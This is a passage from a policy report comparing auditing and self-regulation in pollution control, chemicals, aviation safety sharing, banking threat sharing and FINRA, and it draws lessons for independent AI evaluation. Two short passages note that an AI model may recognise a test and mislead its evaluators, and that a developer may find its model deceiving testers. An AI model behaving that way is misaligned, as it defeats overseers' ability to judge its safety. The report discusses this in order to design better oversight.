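About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could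 also be chance.

The reason seems to be that honest reports gave the worst polluters a stronger incentive to clean up, because they faced harsher penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over, and such a plant could expect a letter instead.

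Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though it offers some hints. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began, although other things could have changed that year. After a surprise back-check at one of their clients, auditors also reported more accurately on plants under the old rules.

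Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay, checks, or random assignment would work well alone. An auditor with higher pay and no checks could pocket the extra money and invent the readings as before. If there were checks but plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. With random assignment alone, plants could still bargain the fee below the cost of doing the work.

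### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have weak incentives to tell the truth in every market where the audited firm hires them. UL does not fit this view well, since its label has stayed valuable for a century while manufacturers paid the fees. One likely explanation is that manufacturers needed a label that insurers and electrical inspectors would believe, so UL could have lost its business if they had stopped believing it. In Gujarat, the regulator barely looked at the audits because it did not trust them, so a plant only needed a cheap document to file.

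AI evaluators are somewhere between the two. Governments and journalists read their reports, but a developer can choose a different evaluator next time. Duflo and colleagues think that a market with only a few auditors gives each more reason to protect its reputation, though they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight.

The simplest lesson is that developers should not choose and pay their own evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few organisations can test the most powerful models, and some may be good at biology but know little about hacking. An evaluator also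 needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors who have that problem.

Back-checks could work for AI too. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, as long as the developer kept the same version of the model available. Rewarding accuracy would be harder. A second laboratory can check a pollution reading, and a second evaluator can check whether a model can complete a particular hacking task, but whether a model is safe to release can't be checked in the same way. Evaluators who expect a bonus for agreeing with each other might learn to make the same mistakes.

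The Gujarat result also depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Better evaluations of AI models would probably produce more honest reports even without such a regulator. There is much less reason to expect developers to act on those reports unless customers or insurers start to demand good results.

UL had an easier job than AI evaluators in some ways. It mostly tested for dangers that people already understood, such as fire and electric shock, and insurers could tell it which products had burned. But a test for one danger can miss another. Merrill's first report, in March 1894, was on a type of asbestos paper, which he found to be fireproof but a poor electrical insulator. UL acknowledges that its work helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, long before it proved deadly to people who inhaled it. AI evaluators have far fewer past accidents to learn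 from, and there may be no test yet for the most important danger.

A listed product is also supposed to stay the same, so UL inspects factories to catch manufacturers that change the design or let quality slip. Copies of an AI model are identical, so an evaluator does not need to check for variation between them. But the developer may update the model or connect it to new tools that let it do things it could not do in the test. The nearest equivalent of a factory inspection would be a rule requiring a new evaluation for every important change, and somebody other than the developer would have to decide which changes are important.

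The hardest difference to address between breakers and AI models is that a model may recognise a test. People had to rig the tests at Federal Pacific, but a model could mislead an evaluator without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it. UL can guard against a dishonest manufacturer by buying a breaker in a shop and testing it in its own laboratory, but a model could recognise a test in any laboratory. Evaluators would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or enough access to its internals to see whether it has recognised the test.

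## Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme

In 1988 the American chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. For more than 15 years the industry tried to do without compulsory outside checks under the code, whereas makers of electrical goods relied on Underwriters Laboratories. The association wanted its members to become safer and cleaner, and the public to think better of them. In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier.

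The idea came from Canada. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe a survey by Dow Canada in the early 1980s. People living within six kilometres of a Dow plant judged the company itself, but people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. A well-run company could therefore do little on its own to improve its reputation. The Canadian trade association had written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but some members hesitated to sign because their lawyers feared a judge might hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership. In 1994 it introduced outside verification, about a decade before the Americans made it compulsory.

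### What members promised and who checked

Every member of the American association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning with neighbouring communities, but set no targets for results. For instance, members had to keep reducing their waste, but King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

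Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that there was no deadline at first, and that only a consultant who added up the results knew how any one member was doing. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

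In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow companies to a committee of its board. Board members and staff urged these companies to do more, and some of the companies reportedly resigned. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show them the list.

Companies could also ask for a visit from a verification team of industry managers and outsiders. About half had done so by July 2000. The team checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it.

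### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could check the members' progress because the Environmental Protection Agency makes factories above a certain size report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. They collected the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

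To measure emissions, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year. A plant that emitted more than the estimate counted as dirty, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

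Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that method is weak here because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Compared with the years before the programme, the average yearly cut in emissions after 1990 was about 11 percentage points larger among non-members but only about 2 points larger among members.

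King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, and so looked dirtier than they were. Members might also have improved in ways that the emissions reports do not cover.

A further difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly whatever the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a company would be a member from the characteristics of its other plants, which could influence its decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not directly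 clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

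The exact figure is open to some doubt. The method fails if a company uses in Louisiana what it learned about cutting pollution in New Jersey, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for this. The result also depends heavily on the correction for which companies joined. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reported that air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among members from 1990 to 2000 and by 2.6 percent a year among non-members. Members look better in this simple comparison, perhaps because dirty plants have more easy cuts to make. After the correction, the earlier version mostly found that membership made no difference, though a few calculations showed increases in pollution of 7 to 9 percent. The two research teams give good reason to think that Responsible Care did not make members cut pollution faster, but the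 evidence that it made them pollute more is weaker.

### Joining for the name and leaving the work to others

King and Lenox attribute these results to two problems that economists expect in any club with a good reputation and no real entry test. One is adverse selection, which means that the wrong companies join. Dirty companies are more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns, so they gain more from the Responsible Care name. After an accident, they can say they were following accepted practice. Outsiders cannot easily tell them from clean members, so clean members get less credit for being clean.

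The evidence for adverse selection is mixed. More polluting companies were more likely to be members, but the trade association required all its existing members to adopt the code, so many of these companies had not joined to benefit from the programme's reputation. King and Lenox also found no sign that polluting companies rushed to join after 1990 or that cleaner ones left to avoid being associated with them.

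Free riding means that a company benefits from the industry's shared reputation but leaves the others to pay for it. Suppose a company spends $1 million on cleaner equipment, which raises the value of that reputation by $5 million. If 160 companies share the benefit equally, the company gets back only about $31,000. All of them would come out ahead if everyone paid, but each does better by letting the others pay. A large company that received a quarter of the benefit would get back $1.25 million, so it would profit from spending the money even if nobody else did. This fits Lenox's remark in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that many members were doing next to nothing and were cancelling out the efforts of large companies such as DuPont.

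Responsible Care seems to have worked better on accidents than on pollution, perhaps because a member has less reason to free-ride when its own carelessness harms it. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran). *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A simpler method that matched members with similar non-members gave less than a quarter of that effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

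A voluntary code can include penalties if customers want them. Chemical distributors set up their own version of Responsible Care in 1991 because the manufacturers that supplied them had begun to inspect them under the programme. In 1995 the distributors' association expelled three companies for refusing to have Underwriters Laboratories review their environmental policies. It later expelled nine more that would not let auditors visit. Nash thinks the distributors accepted this because a good record helped them keep doing business with the manufacturers. The manufacturers were thus stricter with their distributors than with each other.

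### Outside auditors from 2005

The American Chemistry Council announced a major overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules by then covered 75 percent of what the programme required, up from 13 percent in 1988. The programme therefore no longer required much beyond the law. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditing firm, and the first round had to be complete by the end of 2007.

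Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. Kuraray, a member company, needs certification for 30 percent of its American sites in each cycle, according to its *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*. The auditors read records, watch work and interview employees, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*. The Council sets the criteria for auditing firms, and a national accreditation board monitors them. A company that does not complete and pass its audits is accountable to the Council.

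King was hopeful about these changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry had responded constructively after some initial resistance, and that his newer research suggested a positive effect. Later studies that covered more years after the change did not find one:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how members and non-members changed after 2005. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions.
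- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect.

Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. Or it may have had no effect, because the auditors certify a company's management system and not its emissions. A company can pass if it sets goals, assigns people to them and keeps good records, even if it pollutes more than its competitors. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, had to measure the pollution.

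### The industry's reply

Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care for the Council, responded to the early criticism in 2002. He told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was taking the research seriously and had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. He added that the United Nations' Johannesburg summit had recognised the programme as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind.

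Nowadays the Council publishes its members' results. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) lists these changes since 2017:

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas intensity | 14% |
| Energy intensity | 5% |
| Sulphur oxide emissions intensity | 39% |
| Nitrogen oxide emissions intensity | 15% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 6% |

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that the rate of employee injuries and illnesses fell 26 percent over the same period, as did distribution incidents. It also reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004.

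If the figures are accurate, members have become safer and pollute less per unit of production. But most of the environmental figures are intensities, which measure pollution relative to production. If a company cuts its greenhouse gas intensity by 14 percent and increases production by 20 percent, its total emissions rise by about 3 percent. The number of audits is a measure of effort, and the public cannot learn from it what the auditors found.

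The figures also cannot show that Responsible Care caused the improvement, because the Council does not compare its members with other companies. Total toxic emissions from American chemical plants fell by nearly half in the decade that King and Lenox studied, so even a member that was improving more slowly than the industry could have published encouraging numbers. Canadian members cut their emissions by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, but Moffet and colleagues attribute part of this to government targets and reporting rules. And since the Council's figures start in 2017, they are of little use for judging a certification scheme that began in 2005.

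### What a voluntary AI code would need

A developer with weak safeguards would have a lot to gain from signing a respected AI code, and every developer would be tempted to leave the expensive work to the others. The voluntary White House accord already provides for outside auditors, but they may not be enough to prevent either problem, since compulsory audits made no measurable difference to Responsible Care.

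Members of an AI code would have to promise results that an outsider can measure. A promise to have a process for testing dangerous capabilities is too close to what the chemical auditors certify. A better promise would be, for example, that a model's safeguards will withstand a particular kind of attack for a given number of hours, and members would let an evaluator test this. This is hard because AI has nothing as simple to count as pounds of arsenic, and developers would be tempted to choose tests they expect to pass.

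Someone also needs to collect comparable results from developers that have not signed. The weakness of Responsible Care came to light because the government made chemical plants report their emissions whether or not their owners were members. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Only a government can require every developer to publish its test results and accidents, because a voluntary code can require this only of its members.

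The code would also need penalties, preferably imposed by someone who loses nothing by doing so. A trade association that expels a member loses that company's dues and its influence over the company. Competition law can also limit how far rivals may punish each other, although Canada's competition authority twice gave a favourable opinion of Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest leaving penalties to "informed outsiders", such as the nuclear regulator in INPO's case.

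Free riding would be easier to stop in AI because there are few developers. In the example above, one of six equal companies would get back about $833,000 of the $1 million it spent, so a penalty of $200,000 would be enough to make it pay its share. One of 160 companies would need a penalty of almost $1 million. But six companies may be more reluctant to expel a member, and a developer outside the code could keep releasing models. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if large customers then refused to buy from it, as chemical manufacturers could refuse to work with a distributor, or if a government treated it more strictly.

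## Information sharing in aviation and finance

American airlines and banks voluntarily share information with their competitors. Airlines use the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system to collect records of what went wrong on their own flights. Banks use the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) mostly to pass on warnings about criminals and hostile governments that attack them. A bank reveals much less about itself in such a warning than an airline does when it admits a mistake, so the airlines needed more elaborate protection.

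### How ASIAS handles a flight record

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme with the industry in 2007. The FAA funds the programme, according to NBAA, a business aviation association. The agency chose the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, to hold the airlines' data instead of holding it itself. MITRE does not compete with the airlines and cannot punish them.

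Suppose two airliners come too close while landing, and an alarm in one cockpit tells the pilots to climb. The aircraft's recorder stores the alarm, and the pilots can also file a voluntary report about what happened. At PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews such reports, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board. The records then go through ASIAS in five steps:

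1. The airline sends them to MITRE under a signed agreement. The airline still owns them, and no other participant can open them directly.
2. MITRE de-identifies them, for instance by removing the names in the pilots' report.
3. MITRE combines them with data from other sources, such as radar and weather records, to reconstruct the whole flight. Members agreed to let it match their data flight by flight only in 2015.
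4. Analysts look for similar events in the pool. One close call may be bad luck, but 50 at the same runway suggest a problem with its procedures.
5. Each airline can compare its own record with the average for all participants. If analysts find a hazard that affects the wider system, teams from industry and government work out a remedy, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

ASIAS forbids participants to use the data for punishment. Its benchmarks let an airline compare itself with the industry but not with a named rival, so no airline can use them to advertise that it is safer than another. CANSO (2024), an association of air traffic control organisations, has a similar scheme with more explicit rules. Its members may not use each other's data for oversight, competition or lawsuits.

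Airlines also need to know that journalists and lawyers cannot get the data from the FAA. A federal statute lets the agency withhold safety information that companies provide voluntarily, even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed this protection for the team that replaced ASIAS's executive board. An FAA official and an industry executive co-lead the team. The FAA finalised the order in October 2026, and AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* reports that the protection can last indefinitely. It does not cover crime, deliberate falsification or recklessness.

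ASIAS began with seven airlines. The NTSB counted 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines and over 150 organisations from general aviation (private and business flying). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an airline that joins gives MITRE's analysts access to its data and is among the first to receive their findings. This exchange resembles the report-for-report rule in the two-firm example.

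### A success in Denver and a failure in Washington

In Denver, aircraft landing on two neighbouring runways were setting off each other's collision alarms. ASIAS analysed the risk for a team from the FAA and the industry. Its analysis led in 2022 to a new approach to one runway, angled three degrees from the old one and meant to reduce the alarms. ASIAS describes the change as the end of a decade of work, so the system can be slow even when it succeeds. ASIAS can also find hazards before anyone is hurt. In 2014 the industry adopted its first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident to prompt them.

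Three years after the Denver change, ASIAS failed to prevent a collision of the kind it had studied. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found that there had been many warnings:

- Pilots' reports in ASIAS described 85 close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year.
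- Radar data showed helicopters on two nearby routes coming within 500 feet of airplanes using the airport 5.6 times a month on average, or about 67 times a year.
- By a much looser measure, helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month.

Most of the 390 encounters may have been harmless, because pilots in Washington often kept clear of other aircraft by sight. But even by the stricter radar measure, pilots seem to have reported only a minority of the close calls. They may not have noticed some, or thought them too ordinary to mention.

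ASIAS had access to the data behind the figure of 390 but did not monitor it. It had noticed some risk farther from the airport, where cockpit alarms had told pilots to climb or descend. It had little alarm data from close to the runway, because the alarm system does not give those instructions to an airplane descending below 900 feet. The system still gives a weaker warning at lower altitudes, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save those warnings in the data their airlines analysed. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and data submitted by PSA took three to six months to appear in the benchmarks.

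Better information sharing might not have been enough. Controllers at the airport had been proposing changes to the helicopter route since a near-collision in 2013, and the FAA repeatedly failed to act. The NTSB criticised the agency for missing a risk that its own data showed.

An operator also cannot learn from de-identified trends that it is causing the problem. Most helicopter operators did not know that they had been setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB wants the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in a close call and to publish a database of where aircraft come too close. Much of the data could come from radar, so the FAA could publish it without revealing what any pilot had admitted.

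### How banks exchange warnings

The financial industry founded FS-ISAC in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries that run critical services to share information about threats. It is a nonprofit with thousands of members, including banks, insurers and payment companies. Its members govern and fund it, with larger firms paying higher fees, whereas the FAA pays for ASIAS.

Suppose a bank receives a fake invoice with a malicious program attached. Its security staff record the sender's address and the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that identifies the file. They send these to FS-ISAC, under the bank's name or anonymously. Other banks can then block the same file. They have to act fast, because criminals can easily change the address or the file.

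The sender also labels the warning to show how widely recipients may share it. FS-ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it directly |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
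| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A bank might mark the criminals' address green so that it spreads quickly, but use red for a description of how they got past its defences. The labels work, despite having no legal force of their own, because a member that leaks a red message can expect to receive less information in future.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

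A bank's lawyers could still worry that a court might treat an exchange between rivals as collusion, or that a customer might sue because the bank had passed on personal details. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with many of these worries. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

- Companies do not break antitrust law by giving each other information about cyber threats.
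- They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for threats, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- The public cannot get the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- A company that shares information does not give up its trade secrets or legal privilege in it.
- Federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity.

The act is in force as of early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse for a few days at the end of January 2026, and then renewed it with retroactive effect from the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. A stopgap funding law later moved the deadline from September 2026 to December.

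The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Thirty-five business associations, including banking groups, asked Congress in November to keep the extension. But Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports. Some lawmakers also fear that the defence bill will fail for the first time in decades, because Congress is divided over its cost and the war with Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

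Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the act's lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared. This is weak evidence that they could do without the act, since the lapse was short and they could reasonably expect Congress to renew the law. Sharing might fall if the act ended permanently. The Treasury's Gold Eagle programme, in which companies and agencies work together to find and fix software flaws quickly, also relies on the act. Industry associations quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that the programme would be at risk without the act.

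### Why warnings are easier to share than mistakes

There is little public evidence on how many FS-ISAC members send warnings and how many only read them. The federal government's own threat-data exchange, set up under the 2015 act, offers a rough comparison. Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to it, while about 190 were receiving data. Banks may be more willing to share with each other than with a government department, so the proportion of FS-ISAC members that send warnings could be much higher.

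Members that receive warnings without sending any do less harm here than the free riders in Responsible Care. A bank has to identify an attack anyway to protect itself, and telling the others takes little extra effort. In the two-firm example, a firm that sent a report lost 4 and gained only 1. If a firm loses only 0.5 by sending a warning about a criminal and still gains 1, it comes out ahead by 0.5 even if it never gets anything back.

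A firm takes a much greater risk when it reports its own fault. The report may lead to lawsuits, attention from a regulator and lost customers, and competitors may learn how the firm works. A bank faces some of the same risks when it warns others about a successful attack, because the warning reveals that its defences failed.

De-identification is one reason airlines share information about their faults despite these drawbacks. Another is that federal rules already require an airline like PSA to have a system for managing safety risks, so it has to look for its own mistakes whether or not it shares them. Aircraft also record much of the data automatically, and an airline that sends all its recorder data cannot easily leave out the worst problems.

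### The problem with six developers

AI developers have both kinds of information. An attempt to steal a model resembles an attack on a bank, and the 2015 act protects warnings about such attempts. A developer's discovery that its own model deceives testers is more like an airline's mistake, and the act probably wouldn't cover most such discoveries because they have little to do with cybersecurity. The developers' sharing agreement covers outside threats as well as weaknesses and dangerous abilities in their models.

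De-identification would protect AI developers much less than it protects airlines. Suppose an anonymous report goes to every member of a group, and each member guesses at random which of the others sent it. Among 45 airlines, a member has a 1 in 44 chance of guessing correctly. Among six developers, the chance is 1 in 5. If the report mentions a feature that only two of the six offer, the chance rises to 1 in 2 for the four without it, and the other developer that offers it knows who sent the report.

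Benchmarks can also reveal information about an individual firm. Suppose an intermediary publishes its members' average number of safety incidents per million uses, or per million flights, rounded to a whole number. The existing members average exactly 8. A new member joins with a rate of 32, and the other members' rates stay the same.

| Existing members | Average before | Average after | What the newcomer's rate could be |
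|---|---|---|---|
| 45 airlines | 8 | 9 | About 9 to 99 |
| 5 developers | 8 | 12 | About 27 to 37 |

The airlines' average hardly moves when a newcomer joins, so the newcomer could be almost normal or terrible. With developers, anyone who knows which one joined can work out that its rate is at least three times the old average. The intermediary could round the numbers more heavily or publish them less often, but that would make them less useful. Written reports have the same problem, because to fix a flaw, a developer may need to know how the model was trained, and those details may identify the sender.

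If evaluators and companies that build products on the models could also send reports, a report about one developer's model could have come from many sources. This would hide who reported a flaw but not whose model had it. The intermediary could also send out only the remedy, if other developers trusted the intermediary enough to act without seeing the evidence.

Otherwise developers may have to accept that their rivals will know who reported what, and rely on rules about what anyone can do with the information. A small group can enforce some of these rules itself by shutting out firms that leak. But a private intermediary cannot stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its reports, or promise that a regulator will not use them against the developer. The FAA's promise not to punish airlines for what they reported was valuable because the FAA had the power to punish them. No federal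 agency has comparable power over AI developers, so none can make them an equally valuable promise.

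## Securities: FINRA and the SEC behind it

AI developers name the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers, as their model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring an AI version of it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or pays for to write and enforce rules for its members. It has far more power over its members than INPO or the chemical industry's association has over theirs, mainly because federal law requires most stockbrokers to join.

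### What FINRA can do to a broker

FINRA's members are broker-dealers, firms that trade shares, bonds and other securities for customers or for themselves. The Securities Exchange Act generally requires firms that trade with the public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. The firms' salespeople also have to register and pass exams.

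FINRA writes the rules its members must follow, for example on which investments suit a customer, what a firm may say in its advertising and how it supervises its staff. Members advise on new rules and share the seats on FINRA's board with representatives of the public.

FINRA also checks whether firms follow the rules. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It cannot issue subpoenas, but it can demand documents and testimony from its members and punish those that refuse.

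When FINRA's staff bring a disciplinary case, a hearing panel decides it, and people from other member firms can sit on the panel. The losing side can appeal to a council of industry and outside members. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar a person from working for any member firm. An expelled firm usually has to close, because it can no longer trade with the public.

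FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts operating expenses at $1,224 million, about 11 times INPO's budget. Roughly two thirds of FINRA's revenue comes from fees based on each firm's income, trading volume and number of registered salespeople. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and exams. Like a utility in INPO, a broker helps pay its examiner but cannot choose it. FINRA leaves fines out of its budget and ignores them when it sets pay, so its staff earn nothing extra by imposing them.

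FINRA expels and bars far fewer members than it used to. The older figures below come from *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) and include actions by the two bodies whose regulatory work FINRA took over in 2007.

| | 2004–2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member firms | 4,895 (end of 2008) | About 3,200 |
| Registered people | 664,975 (end of 2008) | About 630,000 |
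| Staff | About 2,800 (2009) | About 3,700 |
| Fines | $97.4 million a year | $77.6 million |
| Repayments to customers | $105 million a year | $17.1 million |
| Firms expelled | 21 a year | 1 |
| People barred | 433 a year | 187 |

The single expulsion in 2025 was in line with recent years, since FINRA's *Key Statistics* show between one and seven a year from 2020 to 2024. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, securities lawyer Brian Rubin attributes the recent fall in cases to a strong stock market, fewer brokers, and FINRA settling more problems informally. An outsider cannot easily tell an informal settlement from leniency. A $26 million fine on Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the total amount FINRA fined in 2025.

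### The Maloney Act and the SEC's powers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets, already oversaw the stock exchanges in the 1930s. But thousands of small brokers traded outside the exchanges, and policing them all would have required a much bigger agency. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations to do that work if the associations registered with the SEC and accepted its supervision. FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered the next year.

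Membership was voluntary at first. The act let members deny nonmembers the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive for many firms. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983.

The SEC controls FINRA in three main ways:

- With few exceptions, a FINRA rule needs the SEC's approval, and the SEC first publishes it for public comment. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
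- A firm or person that FINRA has penalised can appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty. The next step is a federal appeals court.
- The SEC inspects FINRA itself. It can remove FINRA's officers, limit what FINRA does, and suspend or revoke its registration.

Congress oversees both organisations, and its audit office checks how well the SEC supervises FINRA.

These powers are real, but the most drastic one, revoking FINRA's registration, is hard to use because the SEC would then have to supervise about 3,200 firms itself or find someone else to do it. Smaller penalties are more believable threats. In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers for failing to police dealers who coordinated their prices, and the association agreed to spend $100 million on better oversight.

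### How FINRA missed Stanford and Madoff

FINRA had compulsory membership and a federal supervisor when its examiners missed two enormous frauds. Allen Stanford's brokerage in Houston sold certificates of deposit (fixed-term savings accounts) issued by a bank he owned in Antigua. He promised high returns from safe investments but was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. A jury convicted him in 2012.

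Bowsher and colleagues found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The first detailed one was an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to work for Stanford. A FINRA analyst had learned in training that certificates of deposit were generally not securities, so he concluded that FINRA had no authority over them and sent the letter to the SEC. In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office referred the case back to FINRA, with five pages explaining why the returns looked "too good to be true".

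By then an examiner in FINRA's Dallas office was already suspicious. Stanford's bank paid the brokerage 3 percent of each deposit every year, while the referral fees he had seen elsewhere were rarely more than $50. But he wrongly took the SEC's letter to mean that the SEC was dealing with the certificates, and he stopped looking into them. A second examiner followed up on the letter, and a FINRA lawyer repeatedly told her that the certificates were not securities. Her examination led to a $10,000 fine over advertising.

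The examiners could have avoided the legal problem by checking whether customers had sold shares to buy the certificates. If customers had, the laws against securities fraud would have applied whatever the certificates' legal status, but nobody checked. The Dallas office did not send the SEC's letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008. The SEC shut the scheme down two months later, when investors had about $7.2 billion in it.

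Nobody seems to have warned FINRA about Bernard Madoff, whose fraud cost investors an estimated $64 billion. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* states that FINRA or its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years. But Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate. He kept that business on a separate floor and told FINRA that he had no customer accounts. In 2006 the SEC made him register as an adviser in a database that FINRA ran for the SEC, but FINRA's examiners did not have direct access to his entries.

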